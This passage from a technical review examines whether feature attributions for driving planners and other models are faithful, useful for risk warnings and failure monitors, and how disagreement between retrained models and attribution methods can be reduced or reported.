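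The CausalAgents labels mix the last two questions. The paper defines a road user as non-causal if deleting it would leave the vehicle's actual path unchanged, which concerns what happened in that scene. But labellers were asked to mark anyone who might influence a human driver, including through actions that never took place. A cyclist who could have swerved but didn't may therefore be relevant under the instructions but not under the definition. Including too many road users is sensible for a benchmark that deletes the unlabelled ones. It is less suitable for grading attributions, since a model could predict the path perfectly without using that cyclist.

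Deleting road users one at a time is also not enough to establish what caused the car's action. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block the car's path. Removing only one would not change the car's action, but a labeller would rightly mark both as causes. Testing a model in such a scene requires deleting both pedestrians together.

These labels are still in use. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) evaluates learned traffic simulators partly on how realistically they simulate causal road users, which it defines as those whose presence "directly affects the behavior of the ego agent". *ControlledShifts* (2026) builds a robustness test from the CausalAgents labels. It holds out the 15% of scenes with the most unlabelled road users, deletes those road users from them, and treats unchanged predictions as the ideal.

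That ideal is reasonable for robustness, but a model can fall short of it for understandable reasons. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues noticed that XHGP assigned high attention to pedestrians and vehicles that took no part in the traffic and only marked the edge of the road. They suspect this happens because the model's map contains only lane centre lines. If so, an attribution that highlights a bystander on the pavement may be faithful, and the bystander may even improve the prediction. The attribution would be scored as an error against the labels, but a developer could use it as a reason to add road edges to the map.

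## Whether attributions reveal a driving model's faults

An attribution can be useful without fully explaining a model. It may be enough that it leads a developer to a gap in the map or warns of a bad plan before the car acts on it. Attributions can therefore be judged by how well they work in automatic warning systems and how well they help people find faulty models. Warnings computed from attributions have done better than chance, but in a direct comparison, signals that required less computation did better than attributions. People have had little success using attributions to find faulty models, although the main experiments on this did not involve driving.

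### Searching six cameras for what a path depends on

The warning signal of Yang and colleagues starts with a search for image patches that reproduce the planned path on their own and change it when removed. Let $V$ be all the patches from the six cameras and $\hat y$ the path that the planner chooses when it receives them all. For a set of patches $S$, let $\hat y(S)$ be the path it chooses when every pixel outside $S$ has a fixed baseline value. Each set gets a sufficiency score for the first property and a necessity score for the second:

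$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\|\hat y(S) - \hat y\|, \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \|\hat y(V \setminus S) - \hat y\|.$$

Sufficiency is never above 0. The search uses a weighted sum of the two scores, $F(S)$.

There are too many sets of patches to try them all, so the program starts with none and repeatedly adds the patch that raises $F$ most. To save time, it first ranks groups of neighbouring patches and then ranks the patches within each group. A patch's attribution is the change in $F$ when the program adds it.

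These scores cannot always distinguish a robust planner from a fragile one. Suppose two cameras show the same pedestrian, and the planner's path if it stops differs by 10 metres from its path if it does not. Planner A stops if either camera shows the pedestrian, and planner B stops only if both do, so mud on one lens would make only planner B drive on. With equal weights, each camera's patch still scores 10 for both planners. For planner A, the first patch is enough to reproduce the stop, so sufficiency rises from −10 to 0. Necessity rises from 0 to 10 only with the second patch, because the planner still stops if one patch remains. For planner B, the same two gains occur in the opposite order.

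Yang and colleagues then assign the absolute scores to pixels and divide by the total, which gives each pixel a share $p$ of the attribution. They compute three statistics from these shares:

- The attribution entropy, $H = -\sum p \log p$, is low if a few pixels hold most of the attribution. If $n$ pixels share it equally, $H = \log n$.
- The within-camera variance is the average squared distance between the attribution in an image and its centre, weighted by each camera's share.
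- The cross-camera Gini coefficient measures how unequally the cameras share the attribution. With $m_c$ for the total attribution of camera $c$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{c'} |m_c - m_{c'}|}{2 \cdot 6 \cdot \sum_c m_c}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all six cameras have equal totals and 5/6 if one camera has everything.

The theory is that a planner is fragile if it relies on little evidence, so low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient should indicate risk. The published tables cannot confirm those directions, because the researchers flipped signs where necessary so that a higher value always means more risk. In their discussion, they list spatially diffuse reliance among the patterns that accompany risk, although the theory links risk to low variance.

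Dividing by the total also removes information about how much the images affect the planned path. If blanking out the cameras moves one planner's path by 5 metres and another's by 5 centimetres, the two can still have the same three statistics, so these would not reveal that the second planner nearly ignores its cameras.

### How well the statistics predict bad plans

The tests covered the planners BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. A plan counted as a collision if the car's outline would overlap a recorded obstacle at any point on the path. Path error was the average distance from the path the human driver took. The table gives the AUROC for collisions, where 0.5 is chance, and the rank correlation with path error, where 0 is chance:

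| Predictor | Collision: BridgeAD | Collision: UniAD | Collision: GenAD | Path error: BridgeAD | Path error: UniAD | Path error: GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Within-camera variance | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cross-camera Gini | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
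| Number and layout of objects | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Ten other scene facts | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Ten facts and all three statistics | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All three, computed with RISE | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The result does not seem to come from overfitting. When fitted on 80% of the scenes and tested on the rest, the predictor had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.78 for collisions.

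The comparison with object layout makes the attributions look better than they are. The ten other facts, which include the car's speed, the number of objects within 5 metres and the number of road users approaching, need no attributions. On BridgeAD and UniAD, their AUROC was 0.07 to 0.08 below that of the attribution statistics. Adding the attribution statistics to the ten facts still raised the AUROC by about 0.10 on both planners. On GenAD, the ten facts' AUROC of 0.48 is suspicious, because speed alone had an AUROC of 0.65 and a regression that includes speed should not do worse than chance on the data used to fit it. The attributions' large lead on GenAD may therefore be partly due to an error in the analysis.

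RISE weakened the warnings and also changed the best single predictor of GenAD's collisions, which was within-camera variance with the original method and the Gini coefficient with RISE. It is therefore risky to conclude from one method that GenAD's particular weakness is relying on too small an area of each image.

To check faithfulness, Yang and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 random samples. They also included EAGLE, a slower method that searches patch by patch without forming groups. Higher is better for insertion, lower for deletion:

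| Planner | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.65 | 0.42 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.81 | 0.15 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.21 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.88 | 0.15 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.59 | 0.25 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.84 | 0.08 | 658 |
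| GenAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.11 | 174 |

The researchers describe their method as far ahead of RISE and only slightly behind EAGLE. That is fair for BridgeAD and GenAD, but for UniAD their method's insertion score is closer to RISE's than to EAGLE's. Both search methods, theirs and EAGLE, also have an advantage by design, because they select patches for nearly the same property that the insertion and deletion tests measure.

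They explain RISE's weaker warnings by its lower faithfulness. This fits the results within each planner but not across planners. RISE had its lowest insertion score on GenAD (0.59) and its highest on UniAD (0.74), yet its collision warnings were better on GenAD (0.73, against 0.65 on UniAD). With only three planners, this could be chance, but it suggests that an insertion score is a poor guide to whether an attribution will give useful warnings.

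### What the alarms would be worth

Yang and colleagues measured how many alarms would be false, which an AUROC does not show. They defined the tenth of the held-out samples with the largest path errors as high-risk, then flagged the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Precision, the share of flagged samples that were high-risk, was 40 to 42% for the three planners, compared with 10% for random flagging.

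At 40% precision, 1,000 samples would produce 100 alarms, of which 40 would be right and 60 false. Since 100 of the samples are high-risk, the system would miss 60 of them. Flagging more samples catches more of them, at the cost of more false alarms. The table shows the trade-off for UniAD, per 1,000 samples:

| Samples flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | High-risk samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
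| 50 | 22 | 28 | 78 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 61 | 139 | 39 |

If a car processed two samples a second, 60 false alarms in 1,000 samples would mean one about every eight seconds on average. They would probably come in clusters, but a passenger would still not tolerate a car that braked for each of them. The experiment also ranked all the held-out samples before choosing which to flag. A moving car needs a fixed threshold, so the number of alarms would vary with the traffic.

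These figures are for path error, and precision would probably be lower for collisions because they are rarer. Suppose 1% of plans collide, and the risk scores of colliding and safe plans follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.77. A threshold that flags 10% of the safe plans would catch about 41% of the colliding ones. In 1,000 plans, it would raise about 4 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and miss about 6 collisions.

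The method is also too slow for live use for now, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Each sample takes 174 to 1,270 seconds, so a warning would arrive minutes after the car had driven the path. Reviewing recordings is more realistic, though processing 1,000 samples one after another would take about two days with GenAD and 15 with UniAD. But if a recording includes the human driver's path and labelled obstacles, a developer can compute path errors and collisions directly and find all the worst cases. The statistics would therefore be more useful for sorting unlabelled recordings.

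### Planners that never drive

In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded images and its plan has no effect on what happens next. If it plans to steer half a metre too far left, the next image still shows the view from where the human driver was, so small errors cannot build up as they would on the road. Other road users do not react either, so a plan that would have made a cyclist brake may count as a collision or as safe, depending on where the cyclist rode in the recording. A planner that stops for a pedestrian also gets a large path error if the human driver went first.

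A planner can do well on such tests without using its cameras much. A car travelling at 10 metres per second will usually be about 30 metres further on after three seconds, whatever the images contain. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai et al., 2023) describes a small network that used the car's past path, speed and similar data, but no camera images. Its predicted paths were about as close to the human driver's path as those of camera-based planners.

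The car's own speed also predicts the size of the errors for at least one planner. Speed's rank correlation with path error was 0.40 for UniAD, higher than for all three attribution statistics combined (0.30), but only 0.06 for BridgeAD and 0.01 for GenAD. One likely reason is that the same percentage error in speed produces a larger path error when the car is moving faster. If a planner misjudges the car's average speed over three seconds by 10%, the path ends 1.5 metres off at 5 metres per second and 4.5 metres off at 15. This effect should apply to all three planners, though, so UniAD may also depend more on its speed input.

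Yang and colleagues found this known weakness of nuScenes tests by correlating speed with error, which involves no attributions, although they write that their framework recovers it from the structure of the attributions. Their attributions cover only pixels, so they cannot assign credit to a speed reading. If UniAD's planned path depended mainly on the speedometer, the attribution would still distribute its full total over the six images, and an engineer might mistake the result for a list of what determined the path.

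The association with collisions still carries some information. On UniAD, adding the attribution statistics to the ten facts, which include speed, raised the AUROC for collisions from 0.69 to 0.79. But the researchers say that an AUROC of 0.77 in an open-loop test does not show that a planner is safe to deploy, and they recommend separate tests in which the planner drives.

### ThirdEye in simulation

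*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), an earlier warning system, had such a test. It monitored DAVE-2, a small network that takes one camera image at a time and returns a steering angle, as the network steered a simulated car around a track.

ThirdEye's "attention maps" are SmoothGrad attributions, computed from 20 noisy copies of each image, not the attention weights that some networks use internally. The doubts about attention weights therefore don't apply to them directly, but the limits of gradients do. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways to turn each map into a number: its average intensity, its average change since the previous frame, and the error of a second network that had learned to reconstruct maps from normal driving. For each second of driving they took the highest number, and the system gave a warning if it exceeded the 95th percentile for a normal sunny lap.

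The tests included 349 failures in which the car left the track. Bad weather or poor light caused about a third of them. The rest came from faulty versions of DAVE-2, which the researchers obtained by deliberately damaging its training, for example with wrong labels. The system had to give a warning one, two or three seconds before the car left the track. The best configuration, based on the change between frames, caught 99% of the failures with a precision of 44%. The researchers combined the two figures into a score that gives recall (the share of failures caught) more weight than precision:

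$$F_3 = \frac{10 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{9 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

ThirdEye's reported average $F_3$ was 0.85, 49% higher than the 0.57 reported for SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that warns when a camera image looks unlike the training images. However, SelfOracle's score appears to be wrong. For extreme weather, the table lists its $F_3$ as 0.33, but the listed precision of 23% and recall of 87% give 0.68. Recomputing all the scores from the published precision and recall gives an average of about 0.70 for SelfOracle and 0.86 for ThirdEye, which reduces the lead to about 22%.

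False alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the precision figure. The threshold allows warnings in 5% of one-second windows of normal driving, so a car that never made a mistake would still produce about 180 warnings an hour. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced SelfOracle, reports a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, with 77% of failures anticipated.

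ThirdEye's success also does not show that SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that DAVE-2 uses to steer. Average intensity was nearly as good a signal as the other two ($F_3$ of 0.83, with a higher precision of 55%), and it does not depend on where the highlighted pixels are. A map that highlights the sky could have the same average as one that highlights the lane markings.

Attribution maps may still contain information that the camera images lack. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a network trained to predict a steering model's errors did better with the model's attribution maps as input than with the camera images. This is plausible because an attribution depends on the steering model's weights as well as on the scene.

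### Cheaper warnings

Two of ThirdEye's authors later compared it with a different kind of monitor. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained many copies of DAVE-2 from different random starting weights and used the spread of their steering angles as the warning signal. They also tested a single network run 32 times on each image, with random units switched off each time. The test set contained 265 failures from the same three groups of simulations as the ThirdEye study. The table gives averages over warnings one to three seconds ahead:

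| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₃ overall | F₃, extreme weather | F₃, moderate weather | F₃, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| One network, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Five networks | 78% | 94% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fifty networks | 96% | 94% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

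ThirdEye came last overall, behind SelfOracle, which it had beaten in 2022. ThirdEye was still clearly better than SelfOracle at detecting faulty networks. This makes sense, since a badly trained network can fail on a sunny day, when the images look normal.

Changes in the evaluation probably explain part of the reversal. Grewal and colleagues matched the length of the time windows to each simulation's actual frame rate and gave each monitor the threshold at which it performed best, which kept ThirdEye at the 95th percentile but moved SelfOracle to the 99th. Choosing thresholds and configurations by their test-set results also favours the new method, because the researchers tried 30 ensembles with up to 120 networks. Even so, the gap between 0.66 and 0.90 is probably too large for these factors to explain fully.

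The ensembles were also about 105 times faster than ThirdEye, with five networks taking 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. Although differences between retrained models make it hard to say which features matter for a task, differences in their steering angles are a good indicator that the car is about to leave the track.

However, an ensemble's warning does not indicate whether the problem is snow, a strange road marking or a gap in the training data. Apparently the ensembles also consisted only of sound networks, even when a faulty one was driving the car, so they measured how difficult the images were for DAVE-2 in general. A developer would need another method to find out what is wrong with a particular network.

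More recent monitors can cover a full driving system without attributions. *EvoEye* (2026) predicts collisions from the signals that the modules of Baidu's Apollo driving software produce as it runs. In simulations, it took 2.49 milliseconds on a processor and gave median warning times of 4.2 seconds in motorway scenarios and 2.8 seconds in city scenarios. It was not tested on the planners or scenes that Yang and colleagues used, so its accuracy cannot be compared with theirs, but it was at least 70,000 times as fast.

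### Whether people find faulty models

Attributions that are too slow or too vague for live warnings may still help an engineer examine a model before release. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe one case in which heat maps helped identify spurious predictions by a network that detects bus charging stations. Such cases show that attributions can help, but not how often people would miss a fault or see one that does not exist.

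Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They created image networks with known defects and checked whether attributions revealed them. When a network had learned to tell birds from dogs by the background, the attributions highlighted the background. But they did not reliably reveal that some training images had wrong labels.

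The researchers then asked people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw each classifier's predictions and attributions, and judged whether it was fit to sell. They mostly failed to identify defective classifiers from the attributions and relied instead on whether the predictions were correct.

In driving, that habit would lead a safety engineer to miss the faults for which attributions are most needed. A planner that brakes for the wrong reason but drives well in every test scene produces no wrong predictions to notice. Krishna and colleagues observed that when methods disagreed, data scientists preferred attributions that matched their intuition, which would make such a fault even easier to miss.

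Assessing a planner is very different from classifying dogs. Driving engineers might do better because they know what a car should respond to, or worse because a traffic scene contains many more objects that could plausibly matter. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) argue in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust. But they say automotive researchers have not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits and consequences of explanations.

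A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give safety assessors a set of planners, some with a planted fault. Half the assessors would see recordings of the drives with attributions, and the other half would see only the recordings. If the assessors with attributions found more of the faults without rejecting more of the sound planners, the attributions would have been worth the effort.

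### Suspected cues and unknown ones

Confirming a suspected fault is much easier than discovering one that nobody has thought of. An engineer who suspects that a planner brakes for billboards can pick out scenes with billboards, check what the attributions highlight, and then rerun the planner with the billboards removed to find out whether she is right.

Someone who doesn't already suspect a particular fault has to look through attributions for ordinary scenes and try to spot something odd. If a misleading cue appears in one scene in 1,000 and she examines 200 scenes at random, she has about an 18% chance of seeing it at all. She must then recognise it as a fault among all the other highlighted patches. If she follows up everything that looks odd, she will also pursue false leads. With 200 harmless objects or patterns, each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious, she would have about ten.

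In a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case. They added artificial cues to training images, such as a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background, so that networks learned to rely on them. They then asked three questions about each attribution method, which translate easily to the billboard example:

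- If a scene contains a billboard, does the attribution for the faulty planner highlight it?
- If a scene has no billboard, does the attribution for the faulty planner still look different from that for a sound one?
- If a scene contains a billboard, does the attribution for a sound planner leave it alone?

An engineer who already suspects that the model uses a particular cue can rely on the first property, because she can choose scenes that contain the cue. An engineer with no such suspicion also needs the second, since most of the scenes she looks at will not contain it. The third keeps her from pursuing cues the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, and that attributions could point to a cue even when the network did not use it.

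Blurred backgrounds were especially hard to detect. A heat map can highlight a place in an image, but blur is a property of a whole region. Camera exposure would present the same problem. Suppose most of a planner's training scenes with pedestrians came from one city, and the planner learned to drive more cautiously whenever the exposure was typical of that city. The attribution might highlight the road, the cars and the pavement, which all look like sensible things for a planner to use. An engineer who suspected exposure could brighten the images and see whether the planned speed changed.

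## Methods that reduce or report disagreement

Some proposed methods try to remove disagreement between attributions, and others report it along with the scores. Most address either disagreement between retrained models or disagreement between attribution methods, so an engineer first needs to know which kind she has.

### Averaging over retrained models

No single ranking can be faithful to every retrained model, so one option is to rank features by their average over many models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, do this for boosted trees with a procedure called DASH:

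1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree may use only 10 to 50% of the features, which forces the models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Discard every model that falls too far short of the best one (by more than 5% on real data).
3. Pick up to 30 of the rest, each time adding the model whose use of features differs most from those already picked.
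4. Compute SHAP values for each of these models on the same inputs, and average them.
5. Flag the features whose scores vary most between the models.

Averaging attributions over many independently trained models reduces disagreement because chance largely determines which feature in a correlated group a boosted model relies on, and these differences cancel out across models. Training one larger model instead increases disagreement, since each new tree builds on the features selected by earlier trees.

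The researchers tested this on artificial data with 50 features in ten correlated groups. They repeated each procedure 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings. The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.9 within each group:

| Procedure | Stability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 | 6 |
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 | 44 |
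| Average of 30 models that differ only in their random seed | 0.977 | 234 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 140 |

The gain was small here because the usual procedure was already quite stable. On a dataset of breast tumour measurements, where many features nearly duplicate one another, stability rose from 0.376 for the best single model to 0.862 with plain averaging over seeds and 0.925 with DASH. Most of the benefit therefore comes from averaging independently trained models, which a developer can do without DASH's selection steps.

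Averaging is much less effective at reducing variation caused by the data. When the researchers varied the data and the training seed separately, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation with the usual procedure and 16% with DASH, while the share due to the data rose from 38% to 74%. Attributions are therefore still likely to change when a developer retrains on new recordings.

DASH has not been applied to the models in *Rashomon in the Streets*, but their agreement figures allow a rough projection. If the rankings from two models have an average correlation of $r$, two separate averages of $K$ models each should have a correlation of about

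$$\frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}.$$

With 25 models per average, this gives 0.92 for the boosted trees ($r \approx 0.31$) but only 0.51 for the graph neural networks ($r \approx 0.04$). Reaching 0.92 with the networks would take about 270 models per average.

### How many models an average needs

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues claim that averaging at least 25 models brings the rate of ranking flips below 1%. They also give a formula for the number of models needed to order a pair of features:

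$$M = \left\lceil \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil.$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the two features' average importance over all possible retrainings, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores across retrained models. The brackets mean rounding up. With $\sigma = 1$, a gap of 0.5 requires 11 models and a gap of 0.1 requires 271.

The formula and the 1% claim do not seem to match. The number 2.71 is about $1.645^2$, and 1.645 is the cut-off that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. If the differences between scores follow a bell curve, the formula therefore allows a 5% chance of the wrong order. A 1% chance requires replacing 2.71 with 5.41, which doubles the number of models:

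| Gap, with σ = 1 | Wrong order, one model | Wrong order, average of 25 | Models for a 5% chance | Models for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 11 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 16% | 68 | 136 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 31% | 271 | 542 |

Twenty-five models are enough for a 1% flip rate only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and the right answer is to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as unresolved if the average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

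A pair can pass this test even if its order often reverses when the model is retrained. With a gap of 0.1, the average difference over 1,000 models would typically be about 3.2 standard errors, which is enough to pass, but the next retrained model would still have a 46% chance of reversing the order.

### Whether the average describes the deployed model

The main objection to averaging attributions across models is that the car runs only one of them. In the earlier two-frame example, model A uses frame 4 to estimate a pedestrian's distance, while model B uses frame 5. Their average attribution is 0.5 for each frame, which is wrong for both models and would hide why model A reacts late to a pedestrian who steps out suddenly.

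In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) found the same problem in cancer genetics. Bensmail refitted a published workflow on 20 resamples of its patients, averaged the 20 models' attributions and listed the 50 highest-ranked genes. Even the closest model had only 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in every model's top 50. In another experiment, with logistic regression models, the list shared 41 of 50 genes with its closest model, but which model was closest depended mainly on the range of settings the simulated researcher had averaged over. The same check would take little work for a driving model, since it only requires counting how many of the average's top features are also among the deployed model's top features.

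Deploying the average of the models makes the averaged explanation faithful. Because SHAP is linear, averaging the SHAP values of several models gives exactly the SHAP values of the model that averages their outputs. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, credit this observation to Shaikhina and colleagues. In the experiment above, DASH typically kept about 12 models. Running 12 small boosted models in a car is feasible, but running 12 camera-based planners would take 12 times the computation of running one.

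The equivalence requires averaging the signed scores, as DASH does. The short program in *The Attribution Impossibility* takes absolute values first, which can give a different result. If rain scores 0.2 in half the models and −0.2 in the other half, the average of the absolute values is 0.2, but the signed average is 0, which is correct for the combined model in that scene.

### Variance across models as a measure of uncertainty

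An average is less misleading if it comes with a measure of how much the models differ. Laberge and colleagues describe two such measures. Shaikhina and colleagues report the variance of each feature's score over the retrained models, while Schulz and colleagues report how consistently the models rank each feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last step of DASH is similar to the first measure, but divides the standard deviation of a feature's scores by the feature's average importance. The accompanying plot splits the features at the median, so about half always count as unstable, even if all the scores barely vary.

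Laberge and colleagues tested both proposals on five small neural networks trained on artificial data in which the first two features have symmetric roles. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the first above the second. The consistency score for both features was 0.87, which looks reassuring even though a good model reversed their order. The variances were 0.34 and 0.46 for the first two features but only 0.10 for the third. This might make an engineer doubt the first two, although all five networks ranked both above the third.

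Variance can also exaggerate uncertainty when features are redundant. Suppose retrained models split a pedestrian's attribution between frames 4 and 5, with every split equally likely. Each frame's score then has a standard deviation of about 0.29, but the two scores always add up to 1. Reporting the variance of the sum as well would show that only the split between frames varies.

This variance measures uncertainty about which model will result from training, so it is not an error bar on the attribution for a frozen model.

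None of the driving experiments described earlier tested whether this variance helps predict mistakes. The attributions for the boosted trees in *Rashomon in the Streets* agreed more when the trees chose the labelled object, but partly because the attributions then explained the choice of the same object. The ensembles that predicted when a simulated car would leave the track used the spread of the steering angles, which requires no attributions. The variance of attributions would be worth the extra computation only if it predicted failures that the spread of steering angles misses.

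### Statements that all good models share

Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only what every good model agrees on. They first choose a tolerance for error, which defines the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$. For each feature they then find the lowest and highest score that any model in the set gives it for the prediction in question. The resulting interval is similar to model class reliance, but for a single prediction. They drop any feature whose score does not have the same sign in all the models, and state that feature $i$ is no more important than feature $j$ only if

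$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \bigl(|\phi_i(h)| - |\phi_j(h)|\bigr) \le 0.$$

The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no stated order. For the five networks above, the first two features rank above the third but are not ranked against each other.

This avoids the main objection to averaging. A statement that holds for every model in the set also holds for the deployed model, and should hold for the next version, as long as each model's error is within the tolerance.

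Laberge and colleagues predicted the prices of 1,446 houses with models that add up one function per feature, for which the intervals have an exact formula. The cheapest house has no garage, which lowered its predicted price in the best-fitting model but raised it in some equally acceptable models, so the partial order leaves this feature out. Although the tolerance allowed only about \$200 of extra error, the predicted price of this house ranged from \$40,000 to \$83,000. Good driving models could differ just as much over a single braking decision.

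The researchers had removed one feature from every strongly correlated pair, so the experiment did not test the hardest cases. Adjacent video frames would be a severe test. In the two-frame example, frame 5 scores 0 in model A and frame 4 scores 0 in model B, so neither frame has a positive score in every model. The partial order would leave out both frames, and the explanation would omit the pedestrian. If the engineer adds the two scores before the comparison, the sum is 1 in every model, and the explanation includes the pedestrian's distance.

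The other difficulty is finding the lowest and highest scores. A random forest averages trees that were trained independently, so a program can compute SHAP values for each of 1,000 trees and average the $m$ smallest to get the lowest score that any forest of at least $m$ of those trees can give. This method fails for boosted trees, because each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so an arbitrary selection of them is not a sensible model. The paper covers neither boosted trees nor graph neural networks.

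For those, a developer would have to retrain many models and compare them. The resulting intervals may be too narrow, but never too wide, because the sample may miss the most extreme models. Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as more models are compared. If each model independently has a 1% chance of reversing a pair, ten models will agree on its order 90% of the time and 100 models only 37% of the time.

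### Making attribution methods agree

Averaging is harder to justify when different methods disagree, because the average of a sensitivity and a contribution has no clear meaning. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, nevertheless tried six ways of combining attributions on four artificial datasets with known relevant features. They report the best results for their own formula, which gives more weight to accurate models and confident predictions. A prediction with probability $p$ gets a weight of $(2p-1)^2$, which is 0.96 at a probability of 0.99 but 0.04 at 0.6. In driving, this weighting would nearly exclude borderline braking decisions, which engineers may most want to understand.

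A different approach is to change the model until the methods agree about it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a term to the loss that a neural network minimises during training:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(a,b) + (1-\mu)\, p(a,b)\bigr].$$

$\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong predictions, and $a$ and $b$ are the scores from two attribution methods. $s$ is the correlation between the ranks of those scores, and $p$ is the correlation between the scores themselves. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ balances the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement if taken literally. Both methods must be differentiable, so the researchers used the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

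The tests used three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On Californian house prices, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include, the share rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Raising $\lambda$ increased agreement and reduced accuracy further, but the networks still outperformed a linear model.

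Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless attributions. They added random features to the data and counted how often at least one random feature appeared among the five highest-scoring features. For LIME on the electricity data, this fell slightly, from 11.8% of inputs to 9.1%, whereas with random attributions it would have happened for more than 98% of inputs. The attributions were therefore not arbitrary, but the test only shows that useless features usually score low. A method could pass it and still rank the useful features in the wrong order.

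Agreement can also improve because the model has become worse. If training pushed a planner to rely on a pedestrian's distance alone, most methods would rank distance first and agree almost perfectly, but the planner would ignore whether the pedestrian was approaching. Agreement between models does not guarantee faithfulness either, since LIME gave the 27 wine models practically the same top feature although they behaved differently. Consensus training makes the choice of method matter less, but the faithfulness tests are still necessary. It also requires a network trained by gradient descent, which rules out boosted trees.

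### Pruning traffic-sign classifiers

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, tested whether it also improves attributions for networks that recognise traffic signs. They removed 10 to 20% of the weights, before or after training, and applied the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They did not measure disagreement, but clearer and more faithful attributions would at least be less prone to error.

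They measured sparsity with a Gini index over the pixels, so a higher value means that fewer pixels hold most of the score. The table shows the range over three kinds of pruning and, for sparsity, over the three attribution methods. LISA contains American signs and GTSRB German ones:

| Network | LISA: accuracy | LISA: change in sparsity | GTSRB: accuracy | GTSRB: change in sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
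| Not pruned | 97.6% | – | 99.2–99.9% | – |
| Pruned before training | 91.3–94.5% | −0.25 to −0.04 | 94.4–99.5% | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| Pruned after training, then fine-tuned | 94.9–95.4% | −0.01 to 0.01 | 98.1–99.9% | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Pruned after training, not fine-tuned | 93.8–94.8% | 0.00 | 96.9–99.9% | 0.00 |

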